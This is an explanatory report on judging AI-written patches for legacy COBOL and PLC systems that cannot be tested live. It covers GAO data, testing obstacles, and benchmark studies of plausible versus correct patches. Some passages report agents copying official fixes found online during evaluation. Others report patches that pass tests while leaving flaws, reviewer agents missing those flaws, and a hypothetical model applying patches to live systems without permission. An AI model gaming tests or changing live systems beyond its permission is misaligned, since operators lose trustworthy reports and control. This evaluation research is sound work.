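# Trusting AI-generated patches for legacy industrial and government systems that cannot be tested live

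## Legacy systems and why fixes to them cannot be tried live

A legacy system is old software or equipment that an organisation still uses every day, usually with poor documentation and no easy replacement. Banks post deposits on such systems, tax agencies calculate refunds on them, and factories and power plants use them to run pumps and valves. Sometimes the owner has to apply a patch, a change to the software meant to fix a fault or security flaw without disturbing anything else. AI models now find these flaws and write patches for them faster than the staff who maintain the systems can check the results. The staff therefore have to judge a patch that no colleague wrote, in a program that few colleagues understand, before it reaches the live system that real payments, flights or machines depend on.

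Nobody knows how many legacy systems exist. The most reliable numbers come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For its 2025 report *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, GAO asked 24 agencies which systems they most needed to modernise, then scored the 69 systems they named on points such as age, vendor support, security risk and cost. The 11 worst are between about 23 and 60 years old and together cost some $754 million a year to run. Eight of them use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security flaws that the agencies cannot remove without modernising the whole system. These ages describe the code more than the hardware. One of the tax systems on the list is 51 years old but ran on six-month-old hardware when the agency reported it.

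Official data on legacy systems beyond those 69 is limited. The federal government planned to spend about $83 billion, 79 percent of its IT budget, on running existing IT in fiscal year 2025. GAO could not determine how much of that went to legacy technology because the White House budget office does not require agencies to label it. Agencies also define "legacy" differently. The Defense Department counts a system as legacy only if it plans to retire it within three years, which would exclude its contract-payment system from 1964 because that system has no retirement date. H.R. 8408, introduced in the House in April 2026, would require every agency to inventory its legacy systems, according to the IT contractor CGI.

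Only estimates are available for private companies. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (2025) cites the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that Fortune 500 companies developed as much as 70 percent of their software at least two decades ago, and the research firm IDC's estimate that financial institutions will spend $57 billion maintaining old payment systems in 2028. The most common figure is a count of lines of COBOL, the main language of old business software. *SEDCoT* (2026), a paper on translating COBOL, repeats an estimate that more than 220 billion lines are still in operation. No audit supports that number, so it is best read as meaning that a great deal of COBOL is still in use.

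### A COBOL batch system

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) appeared in 1959 and became the first widely used high-level language for business. A typical COBOL system collects transactions in a file during the day and processes them at night with a chain of programs. One program sorts the transactions into account order. The next reads the master file, which holds the balance of every account, from top to bottom, applies each account's transactions, and writes a new master file. Later programs use the new file to print statements and update the general ledger. A separate script in job control language sets the order of the programs and the files each one opens. If an early program makes an error, the error passes through every later program and reaches the statements by morning.

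The Defense Department's contract system is a good public example of a legacy system. It dates from 1964, has more than 13,000 users, and administers and pays contracts with defence suppliers. According to GAO, it still uses COBOL, assembly language (low-level code that usually works on only one make of computer), batch processing, and flat files (plain files with no links between them). The department announced in 2000 that it would retire the system by October 2002. In industry, the usual cases are core banking and insurance claims, which *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) lists among the operations that legacy systems still manage.

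Small changes to this kind of software are risky partly because of how it does arithmetic. COBOL programs calculate in decimal, with a fixed number of places after the point, while most modern languages default to binary fractions, which cannot represent ten cents exactly. COBOL also drops extra digits unless the programmer asks for rounding. If an account earns $10.4279 in interest one night, a program that drops digits credits $10.42 and one that rounds credits $10.43. Over ten million accounts, with the leftover fractions spread evenly, the two programs would differ by about $50,000 a night, and each would look reasonable to someone reading the code. *SEDCoT* lists decimal arithmetic among the features that do not carry over cleanly into other languages. Another is COBOL's automatic assignment of starting values to variables, which means a program can depend on a number that no line of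 it sets.

Shared data files are a second source of trouble. A record in a master file is a row of characters with no labels. A separate text called a copybook defines what the characters mean (the first ten are the account number, the next nine the balance, and so on), and every program that reads the file includes it. Suppose a patch widens one field by a single character and the team forgets to rebuild one of the forty programs that use the copybook. That program now reads every later field one place off, even though the patched program is correct. In *COBOL-Coder* (2026), a project to train models on COBOL, practitioners said a model has to understand copybooks, shared layouts, job control and dependencies between programs before its code is fit for production.

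Some of the rules these systems apply are recorded only in their code. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told GAO that its systems from the 1960s and 1970s contain "hard coded business rules". An odd-looking condition in such a program may be a bug, or it may be the only surviving trace of a law that still applies to a few thousand people. Testers call whatever tells them the correct output an oracle. For much COBOL, the only oracle is the old program itself, and perhaps one or two people who remember why it does what it does. On the Defense Department's contract system, the developers and technical experts average over 60 years old.

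### A programmable logic controller

Industrial legacy systems look different. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small, rugged computer wired to sensors and to motors, valves or pumps. Dick Morley is usually credited with inventing the first one, the Modicon 084, which was built for General Motors. Carmakers adopted PLCs to replace cabinets of electrical relays that electricians had to rewire for every change in production.

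A PLC runs the same loop for as long as it has power. It reads all its inputs, runs its program once from top to bottom, writes all its outputs, and begins again. Engineers call this loop the scan cycle, and one pass commonly takes somewhere between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds. Most PLC programs use languages from an international standard, IEC 61131-3. In a ladder diagram, the program looks like the relay wiring it replaced: two vertical rails with horizontal rungs between them, each rung a set of conditions that switches something on. Structured text is closer to ordinary programming and resembles the language Pascal. A rule for starting and stopping a motor takes one line of it:

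`Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop;`

"Motor" on the right-hand side is the value from the previous scan, which is how the motor keeps running after the operator releases the start button. The same button positions can therefore leave the motor on or off, depending on what happened earlier, so a tester who tries every combination of inputs once has not covered every case. If two rungs set the same output, the lower one usually sets its final value, so a patch that adds a rung at the bottom can override a rung near the top that the patch's author never looked at. Most PLCs also stop with a fault if a scan exceeds a time limit, so a patch with correct logic can still halt a machine if it makes the scan too slow.

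Patching a PLC can mean changing either its control program or its firmware. The control program is the logic for a particular pump station or assembly line. The plant's own engineers or a contractor wrote it, and the plant may still have a readable copy. The firmware is the low-level software built into the device, which runs the scan cycle, handles the network connection and executes the control program. The manufacturer supplies it, the same version runs on thousands of devices in unrelated plants, and the plant normally has no source code for it. Engineers can correct a mistake they find in the control program, but they generally have to wait for the manufacturer to fix a firmware flaw and then stop the controller to install the new version.

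The closest thing to a public government example is the system the Interior Department's Bureau of Reclamation uses to operate certain dams and power plants remotely. GAO left out the make of the equipment for security reasons, so the public does not know whether PLCs control the machinery at those sites, but the system's problems are typical of the field. It dates from 2001 and has gone 21 years without a major upgrade. In July 2020 it failed badly enough to need a full recovery. No vendor still supports its hardware, software or operating systems, and several of its components cannot accept updates at all. The bureau protects it by keeping it off the internet and off the department's network. The bureau planned to finish a replacement in 2020, but that is now due in August 2027, after the bureau terminated the first contractor for not doing the work.

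### Four obstacles to testing

A company with a modern website usually tries a change on a copy, installs it at a quiet hour, watches what happens, and removes it if something breaks. The phrase "cannot be tested live" covers four ways this routine fails on a legacy system. They call for different answers, so it helps to consider them separately.

Often there is no full copy of a legacy system on which to try a change, because the copy would have to include everything that reads the system's output. That is where a regression (something that worked before the change and fails after it) tends to appear. The IRS keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system from the 1960s. GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) found that virtually all of the agency's applications depend on that file's output, directly or indirectly, so a faithful test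 copy would have to include nearly all of them. Old equipment can also be hard to duplicate. The Federal Aviation Administration told GAO that its ageing air traffic systems are hard to maintain because parts are unavailable, and the same shortage would make it hard to build another system for testing.

Some systems can be copied well enough for testing but never stopped. The IRS had been considering a move to a new processing engine for individual tax accounts but decided to wait until after the 2025 filing season. A federal watchdog estimated that waiting could cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The agency accepted that cost rather than change engines while returns were coming in. The IRS has an off-season, but a system that guides aircraft or balances a power grid does not, so its operators have to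 work around it while it runs.

The third obstacle is damage that remains after the fault is fixed. Rollback returns software to its state before a change, but it cannot put water back behind a dam after a gate has opened at the wrong moment, or recover money that the Defense Department's contract system has already paid to the wrong supplier. Tests of these systems therefore have to run where a failure has no real-world effects, which is why simulators matter much more to a dam operator than to a web company.

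The last obstacle is that some code rarely runs, which is the easiest to overlook because the patched system can run perfectly for months. TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026), from the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, describes the annual filing season as a critical time for the agency. A fix made in May to code that runs only when the season opens gets its first real use early the following year, when taxpayers across the country are filing. An emergency shutdown is a more extreme case. The rung that closes a valve when pressure passes a limit is evaluated on every scan, which at ten milliseconds a scan is more than eight million times a day, but the pressure is normal each time. The branch that closes the valve may not run for ten years, and watching the live system during that time will not show whether it still works.

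A single system can face several of these obstacles at once. The dam system has no supported spare, controls something whose failures may be irreversible, and presumably has emergency functions that its 46 users hope never to need. Buying a test laboratory would help with the first problem but do little for the others.

### AI-found, AI-written, AI-applied

AI can be involved in a patch at three points. A flaw is AI-found if a model discovered it. A patch is AI-written if a model wrote it, and AI-applied if a model installed it on the running system. Any combination is possible. For example, a person can write and install a patch for a flaw that a model found.

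Public discussion often conflates using AI to find flaws, to write fixes and to install them unsupervised. In November 2026, a run of outages hit American banks, airlines and government networks, and much of the coverage blamed AI. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) names AI as the cause in its headline, but the article describes organisations pushing through too many patches at once because models keep finding new flaws. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributes the glitches to what Fox Business calls "real-time AI cybersecurity patching". That phrase could describe any of the three uses.

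The more careful reporting on recent tech outages suggests that people were patching flaws found by AI. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, noted that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. This explanation is still only probable. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, began by conceding that the causes remained unclear.

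Mistaking the role AI played in the outages leads to the wrong remedy. If AI found the flaws but people wrote and installed the fixes, neither a ban on AI-written code nor a model that writes better code would have prevented any of the outages. The bottleneck in that case is the number of fixes people can test in a week, so what helps is more testing capacity and better choices about which flaws to fix first. There is room to choose because attackers are known to exploit only a small share of flaws. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck told The Straits Times that, of the 100,000 vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, a little over one percent. If a model wrote the patch, the main questions are whether the code is right, who checked it, and against what. If a model installed the patch, the code may have been fine, and the main questions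 are who gave the model permission to change a live system and why nothing stopped it when the first machines went down.

Clear roles do not settle who is to blame. Forlini points out that the person who approved a bad patch may have been acting on what an AI tool reported, and that the tool may have overstated the danger or recommended many changes at once. A signature on a patch shows who approved it, but not whether that person could see which other systems the patch would affect. That is a reason to record all three roles separately for every change, so that people can later ask what each party knew.

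Most of the evidence on how widely AI is already used on legacy code comes from system owners and suppliers describing their own projects. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco's 98% Rewrite* (2026) reports that Cisco, the network equipment maker, has set out to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years, on an unlimited AI budget. PYMNTS also reports that banks spend up to 85 percent of their IT budgets on keeping decades-old systems running, which explains the interest in replacing them. The US Transportation Department is using AI in its overhaul of air traffic control, and *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports the department's claim about its speed. The Justice Department's head of IT wants to "tear down" its legacy systems, and the November outages strengthened that ambition, according to *DOJ's top IT official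 wants to 'tear down' legacy systems* (Wilkinson, 2026). A shorter schedule is not evidence that the resulting code is correct.

Most of this work aims to replace or explain old code. Patching it in place is in one respect harder for a model, because the patch has to be in the old language, which models see very little of in training. *CoSTAR* (2026), a paper on summarising COBOL, reports that COBOL makes up only 0.0186 percent of the programming text in The Stack v3, a large public collection of code, because companies keep so much of their production COBOL confidential. *COBOL-Coder* found that general-purpose models could often turn COBOL into reasonable Java but did much worse at writing sound COBOL. That evaluation dates from April 2026, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap. It also used only single-file programs, so it did not test whether models can handle the copybooks,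 job scripts and dependencies that can cause a real mainframe patch to fail.

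## What makes a patch correct, and how AI-written patches have scored

A patch is correct if it fixes the fault and everything else the program is supposed to do still works. A plausible patch passes the tests available to its checker, but it may not be correct. Most published success rates for AI-written patches count plausible patches.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, put the two demands into exact form for one class of flaw, in which a program lets people see or change things they have no right to. Take every request *q* that a user could make. An intended policy, P, marks each request "allow" or "deny", and the program makes its own decision, which may differ:

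- Vulnerability: the requests for which P(*q*) = deny and the program allows *q*.
- Over-restriction: the requests for which P(*q*) = allow and the program denies *q*.

A patch is effective if the patched program denies every request that exploits the reported flaw (closure) and still accepts every legitimate request that the original program accepted (preservation).

"Legitimate" is hard to define. The patched program can't be required to accept everything the old one accepted, because the old one accepted the attack. Somebody therefore has to know which of the old program's answers were right, and few organisations write this down. Liu and colleagues note that the source code is often an application's only real specification, but here the source code contains the mistake.

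### The oracle problem

A tester needs one oracle to detect the fault and another to detect damage elsewhere. If the fault is a crash, the tester can easily detect it by running the input that crashed the old program and checking whether the new one runs without crashing. A wrong refund or a record shown to the wrong clerk gives no such obvious sign. To detect unauthorised reading, Liu and colleagues planted a unique marker in each protected record and checked whether it appeared in a response to someone who should not have seen it. They detected unauthorised changes by inspecting the database directly.

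Damage that a patch causes elsewhere is harder to recognise, and well-run open-source projects have the most help in recognising it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) distinguishes four checks on a patch to such a project: whether the program still builds, whether the known crashing input still crashes it, whether the project's existing tests still pass, and whether the tests that the developers added with their own fix pass. Only the tests in the fourth check were written by people who knew what the fix was for.

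The owner of a 1960s tax system may have little more than the first two checks. For everything else, the old program has to serve as the test oracle, so its faults count as correct behavior.

### What a test can show and what a proof can show

Suppose a tester runs the old and the patched program on the same million transactions. One difference is enough to establish that the patch changed something. A million matches establish only that the programs agree on those million. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DEEPDIFF*, build this asymmetry into their definitions. They call an input that the old program handles without crashing, and on which the two programs behave differently, a witness. A witness is conclusive, while a clean result holds only for the inputs that somebody tried. (They use "plausible" for a patch that shows no difference on those inputs, which is a stricter use of the word than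 the usual one.)

Tests usually leave a huge number of possible inputs untried. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

A proof covers all inputs at once. An SMT solver, a tool that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist, can take formulas describing two programs and look for an input on which their outputs differ. If it proves there is none, the programs give the same output for every input, provided the formulas describe them accurately. This condition matters a good deal on old systems, where a patch can fail despite a sound proof if the formulas leave out how a decimal field drops digits or that another program rewrites a file at midnight.

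Proving that the old and new programs behave the same is also too strict a test by itself, because a patch is meant to change something. An engineer has to mark out the inputs on which the programs may differ, and so must again decide which old outputs were right. The engineer can instead prove a property of the new program alone, but a weak property lets bad patches through. For example, "the motor never runs while the stop button is pressed" is a sensible safety requirement for a pump. A patch that replaces the whole control rule with `Motor := FALSE;` meets this requirement but prevents the pump from ever running.

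### Hard cases

A patch can block an attack by refusing everyone, including legitimate users. Sarker and Lahiri give an example from OpenSC, an open-source package for smart cards. A function looked up a file type by name and used the resulting number as a position in a table, without checking that the table was that long. The developers added the missing check. An incorrect candidate patch got one condition backwards and rejected every valid name. It built and passed the project's tests, none of which created a file with a valid name. It also stopped the crash, because no input got far enough to cause it. Running the old and new programs on one ordinary input would have exposed the error.

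A patch that closes a vulnerability by disabling a feature fails to preserve what the system did before. An operator might still choose to switch a feature off for a week while someone writes a proper fix. This is a compensating control, a protection used in place of a patch, and it can be sensible if the operator knows it isn't a repair. The danger is a patch that disables the feature but is presented as a repair.

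Over-restriction can be much narrower than this. The web programming language PHP has a function, `range()`, that builds a list of values between two endpoints, and one combination of endpoint types made it crash. Le and colleagues compare the developers' fix, which corrected the faulty condition, with a more defensive patch, which added a check where the crash occurred and raised an error if either endpoint was not text. Both stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. But PHP is meant to accept a number at one end and a number written as text at the other, and the defensive patch rejected that valid combination. The difference showed up only in a test the developers had added with their fix, which checked the exact list for one such pair.

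A patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying fault, either by skipping the code that crashed or by recognising the one input that testers know about. Such a patch passes the crash test but is not correct, because the fault remains. In a chain of overnight batch programs, this can be worse than the original crash, which stops the run and alerts someone. A patched program that skips the bad record and continues may pass a wrong total to every program after it.

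Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the known crash but breaks a small part of the feature is strictly worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong in general, since a partial fix may still block the most likely attack. But it is true where the operator relaxes another protection, such as network isolation, because they trust the patch.

Legacy owners worry most about bugs that other programs have come to depend on. Suppose a deposit program has always dropped fractions of a cent when it should have rounded them, and years ago somebody added a line to the ledger program to correct for it. A patch that makes the deposit program round would be correct by any test of the deposit program, but the ledger would be wrong that night because it would still apply the old correction. Engineers call this pattern Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum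 Wright: given enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its documentation promises.

That patch is correct for the deposit program alone, because nobody intended that program to drop the fractions. But it breaks the ledger's correction, which was intended. When programs work as a chain, the sensible reading of "leaves all other intended behaviour unchanged" covers the whole chain, so the patch is wrong until somebody changes the ledger as well. A tool given only the deposit program cannot detect this problem.

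Comparing the old and new programs at least shows that a behaviour has changed. In another OpenSC fix, the old program continued after a certain error, while the developers' version stopped and reported it. The comparison tool correctly flagged the change, although the developers had intended it. Sarker and Lahiri treat any such flag as a reason for a person to review the change.

### Scores on tests of plausibility

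The 2025 and 2026 studies differ mainly in how strict their criteria for a correct patch were. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 publicly reported flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go code and built runnable test environments for 230 of them. They gave ten models and three agents (models that can search files, run commands and revise their work) one attempt per flaw. In the main comparison, they also told each system which function was faulty.

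An agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored best. Its patches stopped the attack in 61 of the 230 cases, and 53 of those patches (23.0 percent of the 230) also passed the functional tests. Requiring the functional tests to pass lowered other systems' scores more. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 53 to 41. The successes were mostly simple fixes. These are 2025 models, so the score is best treated as a baseline.

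DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The finalists' systems searched real open-source programs for planted flaws and patched them without human help. A patch counted if the program still built, no longer failed on the input that exposed the flaw, and passed its functional tests. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, which is an impressive result. In the terms used here, those 43 patches are plausible.

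By 2026 scores on tests of this kind were much higher, though on different flaws. Liu and colleagues collected 46 access-control flaws from six web applications, including a medical records system and a cloud storage service. They wrote a functional test for each flaw because the projects' own tests rarely covered the affected feature. Averaged over three runs, Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 79 percent of the flaws and OpenAI's Codex 77 percent. Claude Code repaired 85, 72 and 80 percent in its three runs, on the same flaws with the same inputs, so whether a particular flaw gets a good patch depends partly on chance.

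Models that had only one attempt did far worse, averaging 38 percent, partly because more than a third of their patches would not apply to the code. Often the model had miscounted the lines in its own patch file. When Liu and colleagues let the models see the error message and try again, the average rose to 51 percent. It reached 66 percent when the models could also browse the rest of the code.

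The remaining failures had more to do with the oracle problem. Across all the systems, 2,735 patches applied and built, and 810 of those failed a test. In 588 cases the attack still worked and legitimate use was unharmed, in 169 the attack was blocked but legitimate use broke, and 53 patches failed on both counts. The most common defect was a wrong or incomplete access rule, found in 23 percent of the 2,735 patches, while 6 percent put the check in the wrong place. The models could usually find the right place in the code but were less good at working out who should have access. A model labelled the defects, and its labels agreed with those of a panel of three security researchers on 96 percent of a sample.

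One patch by the Chinese model Kimi K2.7-Code checked for an account property called "disabled", but the program recorded that status under the name "active". The model had not been given the file that defined the property. A model that patches a COBOL program without its copybook is similarly missing data definitions.

### Stricter tests

Le and colleagues measured how many of these plausible patches would satisfy the code's maintainers. They gathered 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, each with the tests that the developers had added alongside their own fix. The agent never saw those tests. Each model's patches passed each check in the following shares of the 112 cases.

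| Model | Known crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' added tests passed | Crash-stopping patches that failed the added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Even with the best of the three models, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. The existing tests passed about 95 percent of the time, whichever model wrote the patch. An organisation that screens AI-written patches with its old regression tests can expect most of the bad ones to pass.

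The 60.7 percent is also only an estimate of the share of correct patches, because a developer's test can be narrower than it needs to be and reject a sound alternative, or miss damage that the developers did not think of. Le and colleagues ran each condition once, so small differences between rows may be noise.

Scores also depend on the set-up. Telling the agent how to build and test each project raised the share of C and C++ crashes that Sonnet 4.0 stopped from 72 to 92 percent, but the share passing the developers' tests rose only from 28 to 36 percent. In separate trials, agents with web access looked up the official fix and copied it, and one found a near-identical earlier fix in the project's own history. Another agent's sound fix was scored as a failure because the agent had added its own test to a file that the developers' test also changed, and the two edits conflicted. A vendor's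 success rate is therefore of little use to an operator who does not know which checks the patches passed and what the agent could look up.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws in code that had already passed its functional checks. They ran seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks, which gave 1,030 usable runs. A scanner and a scoring formula flagged 252 results. The researchers read these and confirmed 170 as silent failures, meaning code that runs and passes its checks but is insecure. Among the 170, the agent had left out a necessary protection in 48 percent, introduced a new weakness in 31 percent, and added an ineffective defence in 21 percent. Often the agent renamed variables or added a length check around a dangerous call without changing the call itself.

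Four of the frameworks divide the work among several copies of the model. In most of their failures, one copy was the reviewer, but it rarely caught the problem. On 26 tasks, three or more frameworks failed with the same type of weakness, and those cases make up 107 of the 170 failures. Agreement between several AI tools is therefore weak evidence that a patch is safe, at least when they all use the same model, as they did here. The 170 failures in 1,030 are not an error rate for current tools, because the model was GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken, and the researchers chose tasks to find varied failures. The reviewers' failure is the more worrying result, though the study could not show whether stronger models do better in that role.

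The size of the job also affects how trustworthy a patch is. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) had models find and repair flaws in small, model-written web applications, then reran the functional and security tests. Repairs were most trustworthy when the model worked on a single file and least trustworthy when it worked on a whole project.

### Checking a patch against the program it replaces

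All of these scores depend on good tests. Sarker and Lahiri's tool, DeepDiff, needs no tests because it uses the old program as the reference for every input that does not crash it. Their study is therefore the most relevant of these to systems with no specification.

The tool adds instructions to the old and new versions of the patched function so that each records the values it writes. A model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both versions and proposes inputs on which they might behave differently. The tool discards any input that crashes the old program, runs both versions on the rest, and compares the records. It ignores memory addresses, which change from run to run, and the order of the writes. Any remaining difference is a witness that a developer can rerun.

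To measure how well this works, Sarker and Lahiri needed patches they knew were wrong. They took the developers' fixes for 118 memory flaws in 40 C and C++ projects and introduced errors into them, for example by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one. They discarded the many damaged patches that no longer stopped the crash, which left 251 wrong patches that did stop it and 134 good ones.

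Running the patched programs on the new inputs and looking only for new crashes or build failures caught 6 percent of the wrong patches. Comparing them with the old versions on the same inputs caught 64 percent, but also raised false alarms on 18 percent of the good patches. Only 29 percent of those false alarms came from weaknesses in the comparison itself. Many of the rest presumably reflect changes that the developers intended, as in the OpenSC error case.

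The choice of inputs mattered as much as the comparison. Inputs made by mechanically altering the one that caused the crash caught only 10 percent of incorrect patches. The model did even better when it read the code without running anything, catching 79 percent with 19 percent false alarms. But when Sarker and Lahiri turned its predictions into real inputs and ran the usable ones, only about 65 percent produced an actual difference. Requiring at least twelve separate predictions before rejecting a patch removed every false alarm but cut the share caught to 16 percent.

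If 300 patches all stop the crash and 100 of them are wrong, which is close to the rate Le and colleagues found for Opus 4.7, a check with DeepDiff's rates of 64 and 18 percent would flag 64 of the wrong patches and 36 of the good ones. Of the 200 unflagged patches, 36 would still be wrong, so the share of wrong patches would fall from 33 percent to 18 percent. This estimate is rough, because errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to catch than a model's own. It suggests that comparison with the old program is well worth doing but far from sufficient alone.

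### Human patches also fail

One objection is that people write bad patches too, and that a fair test would compare human patches with AI-written ones. Few studies can make this comparison. In the benchmark by Le and colleagues, the human fix always passes because they discarded any case in which it did not.

Liu and colleagues ran the official patches through their own tests, and five of the 46 failed. Two blocked the attack but broke legitimate use, two left the attack open, and one left the attack open and broke legitimate use. Counting the other 41 as correct gives the human maintainers a score of 89 percent, compared with 79 percent for the best agent. That gap is smaller than the debate usually suggests, and 46 flaws are too few to measure it precisely. For each of the five flaws whose official patch failed, at least one model wrote a patch that passed.

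Both of the patches that broke legitimate use were in OpenEMR, the medical records system. In March 2023 its maintainers restricted who could write prescriptions. The new check looked up the permission by its name, "prescriptions", but the system identified it by a separate code, "rx", so the check refused everybody, including physicians. A user reported the problem in May, and a fix followed the next day. The other error lasted almost two years. A check that an appointment belonged to a patient treated the first appointment in the list as missing, because its position was zero, which the software read as "not found".

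People wrote both patches for a maintained project, and they presumably understood the intended policy. The mistakes were in how the new check interacted with the existing code around it. Anyone patching a legacy system should expect the same kind of trouble, whether a person or an AI writes the code.

AI-written patches are occasionally better than the official fix. The official fix for a 2023 flaw in Apache InLong, a data-transfer system, passed both tests, but several models also added the missing check to a neighbouring function they had not been asked to look at. That function had the same flaw, which had gone unnoticed for three years, and the maintainers patched it in June 2026. Extra fixes like this are useful, but on a legacy system each unrequested change also adds to the testing.

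### How far the results carry over to legacy systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from maintained open-source software with public code, a working build and some tests. The researchers chose such software because they could not have scored patches otherwise. Le and colleagues used only projects that build and test in under half an hour, and only fixes that came with new tests. They say their sample probably favours better-maintained projects. Sarker and Lahiri included only flaws whose repair was within a single function.

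Wei and colleagues tried to get a working test of the flaw for each of their 1,000 cases, allowing two hours per case, and succeeded with 230. The other 770 are closer to what the owner of a legacy system faces. All 1,000 were published flaws in popular modern languages, and experienced security researchers did the work with the official fix in hand. An agency that wants the same test for an assembly-language program, on a machine it cannot duplicate, starts from a much worse position.

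The models' training data may also have included the official fixes to public bugs, which would raise their scores on old open-source flaws but not help with a bank's private code. Liu and colleagues found almost no exact copies among the patches they sampled, and Le and colleagues doubt that memorization explains their main results, so the effect may be modest. Models released since these studies probably score higher. Neither point shows how well a model does on a language that was rare in its training data, such as COBOL, which general-purpose models struggled to write.

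DeepDiff's central assumption, that any run of the old program that does not crash is correct, needs the most care when applied to an old business system. The assumption is reasonable for memory errors in C, which tend to end in a crash. But a payroll program could underpay a few hundred pensioners by four cents a month for decades without crashing, and a checker built on this assumption would flag a patch that corrected the payments as incorrect.

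## Checking that changed COBOL code gives the same results

Most published work on comparing old and new business code concerns translation, where a bank or agency replaces a COBOL program with one in Java, Python or C that must give the same results. A translation is simpler to check than a patch because any difference between the two programs is an error, whereas a patch is meant to change something. The translation studies are still the best evidence on how well anyone can compare two versions of a COBOL program. Their testers run both versions on tool-generated inputs, run both on real work, or use an SMT solver to prove that no input makes them differ.

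### Generated tests run on both programs

IBM sells watsonx Code Assistant for Z, a tool that uses a language model to translate COBOL into Java one paragraph at a time. (A COBOL paragraph is a named block of statements, much like a function.) *Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (Hans, Kumar et al., 2025) describes the framework IBM built to test the translations. The people who check a translation often can't access the databases and files the program uses, so the framework generates its own tests and simulates these external resources.

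One framework generates Java tests from the original COBOL. It uses symbolic execution to follow each route through a COBOL paragraph (a named block of code) and collect the conditions an input must meet to take that route. For example, a paragraph in GenApp, IBM's demonstration insurance application, adds a customer to a database and has four routes, depending on one setting and on whether the database reports success. For each route, an SMT solver finds values that meet the conditions, such as the setting "ON" and a database return code of zero. The framework then runs the COBOL on a mainframe under a debugger, which stops at the database call, puts in the chosen return code and lets the program continue without touching a database. Finally, it writes Java tests that use the same inputs and simulated replies, with the recorded COBOL outputs as the expected answers.

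The generator aims to cover every branch (each outcome of each condition) because the number of complete routes through the code grows too quickly. Its tests covered every branch in 43 of 51 paragraphs from two IBM demonstration applications, and in 92.8 percent of a collection of 94,524 paragraphs from IBM's compiler team. These figures measure how much of the COBOL the tests reach, not how often the Java was right. Hans and colleagues give test results for the Java versions of only ten paragraphs, nine of which passed all their tests.

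The tenth had a mistake that a reviewer could easily miss. The COBOL loop ran until a counter passed its limit or a flag equalled "Y". The model's Java loop ran while the counter was within its limit and the flag equalled "N". The two loops agree when the flag is Y or N, but a COBOL field can hold any character. If the flag is blank, the COBOL loop keeps going and the Java loop never starts. The test generator can pick any value other than Y for that case, and both of the paragraph's tests failed.

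Checking four GenApp programs by hand took 20 to 55 minutes each, and the framework cut that to 10 minutes or less. It still cannot fully test how programs handle database errors. COBOL programs often check for a specific error code, such as the one for "no rows found", but the translated Java receives the same general exception for any failure. The tests therefore cannot trigger the Java code that handles a specific error.

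In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express (2026) tried to test code that no choice of inputs would reach. Their translator converts COBOL to Java using fixed rules. Six search methods look for inputs that reach new branches. When all six stall, an AI agent makes the same change to the COBOL and the Java, such as making a file read return a particular value, so that both programs enter the blocked code. After each run, the tool compares the paragraphs the two programs entered, the external operations they performed and their order, and the final values of their variables.

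Their largest case was a production-like batch program of 4,114 lines. Searching for inputs reached 110 of its 142 paragraphs, and altering both programs reached another 25. The tests covered 91.9 percent of the branches, and the Java matched the COBOL in all 166 runs. Whenever the programs disagreed, the agent repaired the translator or the test set-up, so the 166 matches show the result after repairs, not the quality of the first translation. The phase that altered both programs supplied 105 of the runs, some of which may involve conditions that the real program never meets. The comparison also ignores any difference in how COBOL and Java round floating-point numbers.

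Ferenczi and colleagues want the Java translation to reproduce even the COBOL program's bugs, because otherwise the people who take over the Java code would have to investigate every change in behaviour as a possible regression.

Branch coverage can also be a misleading measure of test quality. *SEDCoT*, the study of COBOL-to-C translation, compared tests written by language models with tests generated by symbolic execution. The models' tests covered slightly more branches, about 52 percent against 47, but translations repaired using the symbolic tests were better for all four models in the study. With GPT-4o-mini, they gave the right output on 66 percent of a separate set of inputs, against 55 percent for translations repaired using model-written tests. The researchers attribute the difference to the strange inputs that symbolic execution produces, such as unprintable characters and extreme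 values.

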